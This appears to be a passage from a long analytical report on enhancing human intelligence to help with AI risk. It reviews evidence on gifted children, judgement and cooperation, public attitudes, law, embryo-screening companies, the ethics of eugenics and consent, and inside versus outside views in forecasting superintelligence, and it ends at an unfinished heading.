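Even within the top 1% of ability, people with higher test scores tend to achieve more. Many people believe that extra ability stops mattering beyond some threshold, and in 2005, 79 scientists and university administrators signed a letter in *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers. To test this, Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 members of the top 1% into quarters by their scores at age 13. More than 25 years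 later, about 13% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. About one in ten of the top quarter had an income in the top 5% for the United States, compared with one in twenty of the bottom quarter, the same rate as in the general population. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* notes that differences within the top 1% also appear in random samples, so they are not limited to children who volunteer for tests.

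These figures show no sign of a threshold, but most of the ablest children did not become researchers. Of 320 SMPY participants in the top 1 in 10,000, 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university about three decades later. In a similar group of 259 people identified by Duke University, the figure was 4.3%. Others had argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, produced 500 musical shows or earned over $100,000 a year at poker. If a thousand enhanced children made similar choices, only 40 to 75 would get tenure at such a university, across all subjects. Some of the rest would do research in companies, but a plan that needs hundreds of alignment researchers would have to produce far more than hundreds of enhanced children.

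*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports that the level of people's ability predicts how much they achieve, while the pattern of their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicts which field they choose. A single score can miss that pattern. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman used a highly verbal IQ test to choose gifted children for a study, and turned away Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won Nobel prizes in physics. Selecting embryos by a single IQ score has a similar problem.

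### Olympiad medallists

The International Mathematical Olympiad measures talent at the top more finely. Each country sends up to six teenagers, who try to solve six new problems for a maximum of 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000.

Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a PhD in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The standard deviation of scores was 11 points, and a gap of that size between a typical participant and a strong one corresponds to roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

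The gap was much larger for the highest honours. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from one of the ten leading departments. This ratio rests on very few people. Only about nine participants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal, and the comparison uses 145 gold medallists with doctorates in mathematics.

Talent alone was not enough. Participants from poor countries published 34% less than those from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if everyone had published as much as the rich-country participants, the whole group would have published about 10% more. Funding scholarships for teenagers who have already shown their talent would be much quicker than creating new prodigies, and some scholarships cost little.

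### Late starters

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, seem to contradict all this. They reviewed data on more than 34,000 leading adult scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and concluded that the top performers in childhood and the top performers in adulthood are mostly different people. For example, the top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adult players are nearly 90% different people. Children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people.

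The last figure, an overlap of 1%, is less striking than it sounds. Güllich and colleagues divide the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. Because there are five times as many top earners as top children, the overlap could not exceed 20% even if every top child became a top earner. If childhood ability were unrelated to income, the overlap would be about 0.8%. The 1% figure is therefore almost no evidence about whether ability helps. Most adult stars were not child stars, mainly because so few children are stars. Güllich and colleagues also report that teenagers who compete in international junior championships are 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach the senior ones.

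Their findings on Nobel prizes are harder to explain away. The early work of 330 laureates in physics and chemistry was cited less than that of 1,595 nominees who never won. Selection might still account for some of this. If early fame helps scientists get nominated, those who started slowly must have done exceptional work later to be nominated. But laureates had also spent more time on other disciplines and on pursuits outside science than other prize-winning scientists had. These findings suggest that bringing up enhanced children as alignment specialists from an early age could be a mistake. They don't show that a higher IQ is useless, because early citations don't measure intelligence.

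### Would raising a score have the same effect?

All these studies compare people who already differ in ability, and able people tend to have other advantages. *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023) points out that Terman's gifted children came from homes about one standard deviation above average in wealth and status, so nobody could tell whether ability or family background explained their good health. Later researchers compared the ablest 1% of a sample of 95,650 American school students with the most privileged 1%. The ablest were healthier, which suggests that ability itself matters, at least for health.

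According to Nature (2016), Stanley wanted to help SMPY's participants realise their potential as well as study them, and many took fast-paced summer courses. A high SAT score also helps with university admission. Both could have contributed to participants' later success. Lubinski and Benbow answer that differences within the top 1% remain when researchers compare people with similar degrees from similar universities.

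Motivation is harder to separate from ability. Teenagers who reach the Olympiad have usually spent years solving problems for fun. Agarwal and Gaule define talent as a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether it comes from genes, practice or both. A person selected as an embryo for their genes might have the ability but no interest in using it.

Some of the measured benefits are also competitive. If enhancement doubled the number of people as able as the top 1%, universities would not create twice as many tenured posts, and still only 5% of people could be in the top 5% of earners. Discoveries are not limited in this way, but an enhanced scientist may only make a discovery a year before someone else would have.

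Raising someone's ability therefore probably has a real effect, but a smaller one than the raw comparisons suggest. The evidence is strongest for mathematics and invention, while the case for enhancing people now depends mainly on improving their judgement.

### Intelligence and one-sided reasoning

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent decades studying how intelligence and rationality differ. In one experiment, he and Richard West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students learned the same thing about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high test scores were just as biased as the others. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed many such experiments in *Myside Bias, Rational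 Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and found that the tendency to favour one's own side has very little to do with intelligence.

One-sidedness seems to be an exception, because a higher IQ does appear to improve judgement on questions where people have no side to defend. Stanovich's team later built a long test of rational thinking, covering topics such as probability and scientific reasoning, and scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. In a large forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded, people who did better on reasoning tests also made more accurate predictions about world events, though that correlation was only about 0.2.

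Dan Kahan and colleagues suggested that ability might make people more biased. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, they showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse, since only 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but this is easy to miss because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether banning concealed handguns cut crime. They did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points if they were poor with numbers and 45 points if they were good with them.

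The second half of this finding has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered 2021 study and did not find good evidence that numerate people were more biased. In a 2023 paper, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. Being clever probably doesn't make people more partisan, but there is no sign that it makes them less so. The people who judge whether an AI is safe enough to switch on will often have careers, fortunes and theories that depend on the answer, and a higher IQ may do little to reduce the resulting bias.

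### Intelligence and cooperation

The results are better for cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students a reasoning test, then had higher scorers play a repeated game with each other and lower scorers do the same. If both players cooperated, they got 48 points each. If one cheated, the cheat got 50 and the victim 12. If both cheated, they got 25 each. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again.

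A player who cheats gains two points immediately but loses 23 points in each later round if the other player responds by never cooperating again. There are three later rounds on average. The more and less intelligent groups began by cooperating about equally often, but cooperation then rose in the more intelligent group and fell in the other. Intelligence mattered most in games where players had to give up a quick gain for a larger one later, so the more intelligent players weren't simply nicer. In a second study with mixed groups, the less intelligent players cooperated more than they had among themselves.

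This result supports the hope that a somewhat smarter population would govern itself better. It is less encouraging about a race to build superintelligence, because a company or country that expects to win permanently doesn't expect later rounds in which rivals could retaliate, and smarter players might see that sooner. A treaty with regular inspections is more like the experiment, since each side can respond when the other cheats. But all of the players were students, so the experiment compared fairly intelligent people with slightly more intelligent ones.

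### Wei Dai's objection

In 2026 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, raised a simpler objection in the comments under *HIA and X-risk part 2*. If Dai's IQ is 145, about 11 million people are smarter, including the mathematician Terence Tao, who was an SMPY prodigy. Almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but Dai argues that this no longer explains their inaction. Dai concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little to improve the ability humanity most needs, and might create more and harder strategic problems.

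The 11 million came from an AI model, which had assumed that IQs everywhere follow a bell curve with a mean of 100. Benson-Tilsen replied that test-makers set that mean using people in the richest and healthiest countries, and that a lower world average would leave far fewer people at the top. Dai had AI models redo the estimate several times:

| Assumed average IQ | People above 145 |
|---|---|
| 100 everywhere | 11 million |
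| 90 everywhere | 1 million |
| Separate averages, with 105 in East Asia | 7.5 million |
| The same, with 103 or 104 in China | About 6 to 7 million |

The estimates depend heavily on the average score. Lowering it by ten points removes nine tenths of the people above 145. Data on average scores are poor in much of the world, where bad health and schooling also lower scores, and Chinese figures may be too high if testers concentrated on Shanghai and Beijing. But the objection holds for any of these figures, because even a million people is far more than the number who work on AI risk.

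A stronger reply is that Dai should have compared the share of very able people who work on AI risk with the share of everyone else who does. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI risk, 300 of them have IQs above 145, and 7.5 million people worldwide have such IQs. Then one in 25,000 people with IQs above 145 would work on AI risk, compared with about one in three million other people. The very able would be about 120 times as likely as others to work on the problem, even though almost none of them did. Nobody has collected the real figures, and even if someone did, a high ratio might only show that AI safety organisations hire people with technical ability.

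Benson-Tilsen calls Dai's point a good question and is still working out an answer. Provisionally, Benson-Tilsen groups strategic competence with other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding people very unlike oneself and organising large groups. Each requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits can do much more with a higher IQ. A high IQ can also make up for missing traits, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas to work from. Benson-Tilsen concludes that enhancement would still be very valuable, as would good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture for enhanced children.

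Suppose five million people have IQs above 145 and one in a thousand of them also has the other traits. That gives 5,000 strategically competent people. If enhancement made such IQs ten times as common, there would be 50,000, which could be a huge help. There would also be about 45 million more very able people without those traits, and some of them would build AI. Benson-Tilsen explains how enhancement could help even if Dai is right about most clever people, but doesn't show that the 50,000 would prevail.

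Millions of highly intelligent people have had years to hear the warnings, and nearly all of them carried on with their work. Someone who thinks AI is not very dangerous would say that perhaps they were right to. Dai's argument shows a failure of judgement only if the danger is as great as Dai believes. Career choices are also a crude guide to opinion, because a cancer researcher who thinks AI is a serious threat may still do more good by studying cancer. It would be more informative to ask very able people whether they had examined the arguments and what they made of them.

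If the danger is real, Dai's fact also suggests a cheaper plan. Persuading 1% of five million people to work on the problem would add 50,000 people who are already adults.

### Do returns rise at the very top?

Supporters of strong enhancement believe that raising a person's IQ from 130 to 160 does the world much more good than raising it from 100 to 130. Benson-Tilsen marked this claim "citation needed." The fifty-fold gap in Fields Medals would appear even if every extra IQ point helped equally, so it does not establish the claim.

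Suppose achievement depends on IQ and many other things, all of which simply add up, and that its correlation with IQ is 0.4. The chance of reaching the top 1 in 100, or the top one in a million by today's standards, would then be:

| IQ | Top 1 in 100 | Top one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.1 in a million |
| 130 | 4.8% | 8 in a million |
| 160 | 21% | 290 in a million |

In this model, each IQ point adds the same amount to achievement at every IQ level. But going from 130 to 160 raises the chance of a one-in-a-million achievement by about 35 times as much as going from 100 to 130 does, because people at 160 are much closer to the level required.

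This favors strong enhancement if solving alignment is an achievement of that kind. But much also depends on other things, since even at an IQ of 160 only about one person in 3,400 would succeed. If the trend continued to an IQ of 190, the chance would be about one in 200, so a team of several hundred might include two or three such people. If alignment instead needs large numbers of competent researchers, strong enhancement has a much smaller advantage.

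The existing data can't confirm that the line continues. The most able SMPY group had estimated IQs of around 160 or more, and some members reached the top of the SAT's scoring range at age 13. Tenure and doctorates are also poor measures at this level, because a Fields medallist and an ordinary professor both count as tenured academics. Better evidence would come from harder tests in childhood and from measures of adult achievement that have no upper limit, such as how much other scientists build on someone's work.

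Judgement would need its own test. One commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* wished for a "WQ" test that would measure wisdom as IQ tests measure intelligence, and Benson-Tilsen is interested in trying to develop one. Until one exists, researchers could ask the SMPY participants to forecast events, find flaws in technical arguments, and say how sure they are of each answer. Supporters hope that people smarter than Einstein would know when they might be wrong. If they are right, the top 1 in 10,000 should already be noticeably better at this than the rest of the top 1%.

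## Would people accept it? Surveys, law and ethical objections

A method that governments forbid, or that hardly any parents want, cannot supply many researchers. A public fight over genetically enhanced children could also do harm before the method produced any researchers, by using up the goodwill needed for an agreement on AI.

### What surveys find

In January 2022, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) asked each of 6,823 Americans about one of three services: screening embryos with polygenic scores, editing embryos' genes, or a course that prepares teenagers for the SAT. Participants had to imagine that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3% to 5%. For the two genetic services, they also had to imagine that the service was safe and that they were already having IVF.

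| Service | No moral objection | Average stated chance of using it | More likely than not to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |

The moral question covered both medical and non-medical traits, so some of the 58% may have been thinking of heart disease. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) asked 1,427 Americans about intelligence specifically in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*. They found that 37% approved of screening embryos for intelligence, 23% were unsure and about 40% disapproved. But 72% approved of embryo screening in general, and slightly more would vote to allow it. About 30% said they would probably or definitely consider having IVF just to get their embryos screened.

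This support is shallow. Furrer and colleagues showed another 192 people a list of 13 possible concerns, such as eugenics and false expectations, either before or after asking for their opinion. Approval was 71% among those who saw the list last and 43% among those who saw it first. Most of the difference was in the share who were unsure, and disapproval rose only from 10% to 14%. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, warns that such surveys may record first impressions of a general idea more than considered judgements.

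People in other countries are mostly less keen. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* reports that 55% of the Muslim students surveyed opposed polygenic screening and 20.5% accepted it. *What do people think about genetic engineering?*, a review of many surveys, found no public that approved of genetically enhancing unborn babies. India may be an exception. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, about 64% of Indians thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, compared with a median of 14% across all 20.

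Opinion can also change quickly. Meyer and colleagues point out that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. If a gene-edited baby were badly injured, gene editing could lose as much support as IVF gained from that healthy birth.

How much acceptance the proposal needs depends on the method. IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, or 2.6% of the total, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Suppose 38% of those parents selected for IQ, raising their children's average from 100 to 106. Of some 36,000 children a year, about 170 would have IQs above 145, instead of about 50. A strong method would need far fewer willing parents. If it produced children with an average IQ of 150, nearly 1,000 out of 4,000 would have IQs above 160. The plan to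 create alignment researchers could therefore go ahead even if most people disapproved, as long as one suitable country allowed it. Using enhancement to improve society's decisions about AI would require broad acceptance, because it would have to spread through the population.

### What parents can already buy

NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes three American companies that score embryos. Orchid calculates only health risks. Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, while Nucleus Genomics adds eye colour, acne and left-handedness. Screening can cost up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, leading to dozens or possibly hundreds of births.

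Nucleus advertises an expected gain of 14.3 IQ points, but this compares the highest-scoring of ten embryos with the lowest-scoring, and parents who don't screen would get an average embryo. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that by the company's own method the advantage over an average embryo is about 7.2 points, which is close to what genetic theory predicts. When the competitor Herasight launched, it called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

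In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult, and recommended that the company change or drop several claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus said it would appeal. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that the company was still offering predictions of intelligence in December.

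Doctors' organisations are much more hostile to polygenic screening than the public is. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that the screening was not ready for clinics and that choosing traits such as intelligence was outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Companies that sell the screening reply that they have validated their scores carefully and that critics once condemned IVF too.

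### What the law allows

| Place | Choosing an embryo by predicted IQ | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal, with no specific rules | A yearly spending rule blocks it |
| United Kingdom | Illegal | Illegal |
| European Union | Left to member states, many of which allow testing only for serious disease | EU law bans clinical trials |
| China | Rules limit embryo testing to medical reasons | A crime since 2021 |

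The American ban on using edited embryos is a roughly 100-word paragraph that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal for a trial, and nobody can legally run a trial without the FDA's permission. Congress could end the ban by leaving the paragraph out. Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, according to a Bloomberg report that Jewish World Review reprinted.

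British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions that the national regulator has approved. Some patients get round this by asking their clinic for the embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company, although the clinic may not use the results to choose an embryo. British law also requires eggs used in treatment to come from a woman's ovaries. This rules out eggs made from stem cells, even unedited ones, which repeated selection would need. The American rule is less clear, because it covers embryos deliberately given a heritable genetic modification, and a court might not count repeated selection as modification.

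The EU has no single law on embryo selection, though its Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits eugenic practices, "in particular those aiming at the selection of persons". Germany and France allow embryo testing only when there is a risk of serious disease, and Germany makes germline editing a crime.

China tightened its law after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. No law dealt specifically with edited embryos, so a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Implanting an edited embryo is now punishable by up to seven years in prison. Embryo selection is harder to police, and *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* cites evidence that people in China have used polygenic screening.

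The law is therefore most permissive towards the weakest method. Parents in the United States can already pay to raise a child's IQ by a few points, but a gain of 50 points would probably require a change in the law almost anywhere, as well as science that doesn't exist yet.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Several start-ups have tried to prepare for such a change. Bootstrap Bio, which asked on its website why only the smart should have access to "smart genes", stopped work in late 2025 after running out of money. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months before its founders fell out. One founder, Cathy Tie, has since started Origin Genomics. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports both closures.

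Preventive has raised more, $30 million. Its investors include the Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025). WIRED also lists Altman himself. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions, and it does not mention intelligence.

The medical market for germline editing is tiny, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year in which every embryo would otherwise inherit one of 19 single-gene disorders. Max Berry, a biotech founder, concluded on a slide at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded, organised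 the meeting.

Berry thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy estimate that understanding the risks will take much more than a decade, and have called for a ten-year worldwide ban. Both estimates could be right, since implanting an edited embryo takes much less time than finding out whether doing so is safe. A company that went ahead abroad and harmed a child would probably set back the whole field, including work on safer methods.

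### Eugenics

Eugenics comes up in nearly every discussion of the subject, for good reason. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the 20th century. Officials had labelled many of them feeble-minded, sometimes on the basis of IQ tests. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and went on to murder disabled people. More than half of the Americans in Furrer and colleagues' survey were very or extremely concerned that embryo screening would promote eugenic thinking or practices.

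The best-known reply is the philosopher Nicholas Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), which argues that the old eugenics was evil because states forced a single ideal on people, whereas parents who choose freely will follow many different ideals. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, makes a simpler version of this argument in CBS News' *Nucleus Genomics CEO explains how "genetic optimization" tools help parents select traits*, saying that his company only gives people information.

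This answers the charge of coercion well, but it suits a couple choosing an embryo better than a plan to protect humanity, since the old eugenicists also sought to benefit society by changing who was born. Benson-Tilsen's insistence on open access and voluntary use meets Agar's standard, though a government that believed human survival depended on the plan might be tempted to pressure people to take part. Agar's argument also does little to address the concern that society may become less willing to accommodate disabled people if most parents select against their conditions.

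### Inequality and pressure on parents

At $50,000, screening is mainly for the rich. Meyer and colleagues found that people with a degree were also more willing to use it, putting their chance of doing so at 48% on average, compared with 40% for others. Meyer's team warns that small advantages could build up in the same families over generations. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, which a subsidy would not fix.

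A partial reply, implied by Bootstrap Bio's slogan, is that nature already distributes genes unequally and a cheap technology could let more people share the lucky ones. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan adds that enhancements can benefit people who don't have them, as literacy does, and that governments could therefore subsidise them. But a subsidy needs political support, and only 37% of Americans approve of screening for intelligence even when they don't have to pay for other people's screening.

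Parents might also feel they had no choice. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the likeliest users are people who "may do it reluctantly" because it has come to seem responsible. Meyer and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that nine in ten people having babies used screening, and others that one in ten did. Willingness to use it was five percentage points higher in the first group. The effect is modest, but it came from a sentence in a survey, and real neighbours might have more influence. The bioethicist James Tabery also worries that parents who have paid for a clever child may blame the child for poor marks.

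The philosopher Michael Sandel thinks the drive to control a child's traits is itself a fault, because it stops parents from accepting children as gifts. Frances Kamm replied in 2005 that wanting control is not wrong if the goal is good, and that parents can improve a child's prospects and still love the child they get. Her reply is convincing about motives but doesn't address Hurlbut's worry. If every family buys the same advantage in competing for college places, they all pay and nobody gets ahead, though this matters less if the aim is new discoveries.

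### Consent, and children with a job to do

Embryos cannot consent to enhancement. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people whose parents had designed them could no longer see their lives as entirely their own. The usual reply is that nobody consents to their genes, and that parents make many irreversible choices for their children. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Buchanan and three colleagues defend enhancing traits that are useful in almost any life, and intelligence is a strong candidate. Selection is also easier to defend than editing, because a child from a different embryo would have been a different person.

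These replies work if the method is safe. They are much weaker for the first children with genomes unlike any that have existed. Those children would be subjects in an experiment they could never leave, and they might pass its effects on to their own children.

*Singularity crisis ahead?*, a Genetic Literacy Project profile, describes Benson-Tilsen's ideal future as one in which some of the enhanced children have dealt with the threat from AI. A child who grew up knowing about this hope might feel more like a tool than a person, an objection that ordinary embryo screening does not face.

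Britain had a similar debate about "saviour siblings", children whose parents select them as embryos partly so that they can donate cells to a sick brother or sister. Sally Sheldon and Stephen Wilkinson argued in 2004 that people have children for many reasons, and that having a child for a purpose is wrong only if the parents don't also value the child for his or her own sake. Britain now allows this kind of selection in some cases. By the same standard, parents could hope that their child will work on alignment as long as they would be just as happy if the child became a violinist. But then supporters can't assume that many of the children will choose alignment, and most of the very able people researchers have tracked chose other work.

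### The argument among effective altruists

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. It has funded much of the research on AI risk, so supporters of enhancement look there for help. When Benson-Tilsen appealed to the movement in 2026, one reader replied that members had already discussed the subject more than enough, often very controversially. The reader wanted any new post to engage with those discussions and to consider how talk of eugenics affects people who might otherwise feel welcome. Benson-Tilsen accepted that this was fair and said the post was a quick attempt to reach people. It linked to more substantial arguments, which he said earlier discussions had probably lacked. Another reader thought enhancement deserved some funding as a hedge, but should come second to work on AI itself.

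The movement has reason to worry about being associated with race science. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email about race and intelligence from the 1990s, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned what he had written. Participants told Undark that a blogger known for an interest in race science attended the Berkeley meeting. The case for embryo selection doesn't depend on claims about race, because it rests on differences between siblings, which provide no evidence about differences between races. But these associations may put people off before they consider the argument, including some who might have supported a halt to AI development.

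In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose postponing the argument over enhancement until a halt is in place. That would make it easier to build a broad coalition for the halt, but the halt would have to last a year longer for every year the research is postponed.

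## The dispute over inside and outside views

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of 50 IQ points, the hazard-rate model and the argument about the first critical try are all based on reasoning about mechanisms. Skeptics often respond that ambitious plans rarely work out as expected, rather than disputing the details, and some say the same about predictions of superintelligence. The strength of this response depends on when an outside view deserves more trust than an inside one, which people who study the future of AI have argued about since at least 2008.

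### How the outside view earned its reputation

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgement for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had got on from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The education ministry had lost interest by then, and no school ever used the book.

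In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that a forecaster should start there and then adjust for the details of the case. Fox already knew about the other teams but hadn't connected them with his own until Kahneman asked.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people tend to treat every problem as unique. This makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they imagine the plan unfolding and forget how earlier plans turned out. It also makes them too cautious about individual risks, because they forget that gains and losses partly even out over many decisions.

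Psychologists call the first of these errors the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students expected to need 34 more days, but those who finished took 55. Only 30% met their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the new prediction.

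The thesis students' predictions were still useful. They had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so a student who expected to take longer usually did. A supervisor who knew the group's record could have added about 60% to each student's estimate and had a good forecast. Observers who predicted other people's finishing times overestimated them, so an outside view doesn't guarantee accuracy.

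The evidence from large projects is even more discouraging. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that rail projects cost on average 45% more than planners forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If poor data caused the errors, forecasts should have been too high as well as too low, and they should have improved as the data did. Flyvbjerg therefore blames optimism and, where politics matters, deliberate deception by people who want their project approved. AI companies and start-ups that promise edited embryos have similar reasons to be optimistic.

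In his remedy, reference class forecasting, planners choose a class of similar past projects, find out how those projects turned out, and place the new one within that range. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a railway that its promoters expect to cost £4 billion. Investors willing to accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add £1.6 billion, and those who want to cut the risk to 10% should add £2.7 billion. Britain adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among its other users.

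An average can make the worst cases hard to see. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes later figures from Flyvbjerg and a co-author showing that 18% of IT projects cost over 50% more than planned, with an average overrun of 447% among those projects.

Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method may miss outcomes with no precedent. Engineers planning fusion power stations already have this difficulty, since nobody has built one. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they use a mixture of nuclear fission plants, space missions, big scientific instruments and transport projects for comparison. Finding a class for superintelligence is harder still, because those engineers know what a power station is for and roughly what it contains, and nobody knows either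 about a superintelligence.

### The quarrel over superintelligence

The LessWrong contributor taw argued that people should dismiss the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself. Taw grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and by taw's count none of those beliefs had come true.

The economist Robin Hanson also took an outside view, based on earlier jumps in the speed of growth, but reached a very different answer. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He expected the next jump to bring an economy that doubled every week or two. He also warned that people would make excuses for treating the next jump as an exception, partly because inside arguments let them show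 off what they know.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied to both. He said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, after which anyone who had expected things to go on much as before would have looked absurdly cautious. But he preferred not to argue this way, which he called "reference class tennis". He argued that people will say afterwards that AI was like the origin of life if it transforms the world suddenly, like farming if growth speeds up everywhere, and like a failed prophecy if nothing happens.

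Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for predicting when students will finish their homework. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A forecaster with hundreds of similar cases can reasonably rely on them alone. Hanson had only four growth modes, and they differed enormously. Yudkowsky objected that experiments on students and shoppers could not justify ignoring every other argument about AI.

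He later added that nobody should be able to extract such specific figures from so little. The arithmetic supports this. In Hanson's data, each doubling time is 57 to 267 times shorter than the one before. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months, several times Hanson's figure.

For cases with no close precedent, Yudkowsky recommends a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only when the arguments strongly favor one side. One skeptic asked whether such conclusions do any better than chance, and nobody in the discussion could produce a track record for them.

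Hanson answered that it was unfair to accuse him of ending the conversation, since he had spent far more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and had offered much more than that one projection. He sees the inside and outside views as ends of a scale. He cares whether an argument's basic concepts have proved useful. He says it is "easy, way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories, so people should test them on familiar matters before relying on them for remote ones. He asked Yudkowsky to show how well people had previously reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

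Yudkowsky is right that four loosely similar events are not comparable to a stack of homework records. But Hanson's demand for a track record is reasonable, and it helps sort the arguments for enhancement. Polygenic scores have a good record, though only within the range of people alive today. "Strategic competence" and "the first critical try" have almost no record, which is a reason to hold conclusions based on them tentatively but doesn't make the opposite conclusions more likely.

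### Choosing a class to fit the answer

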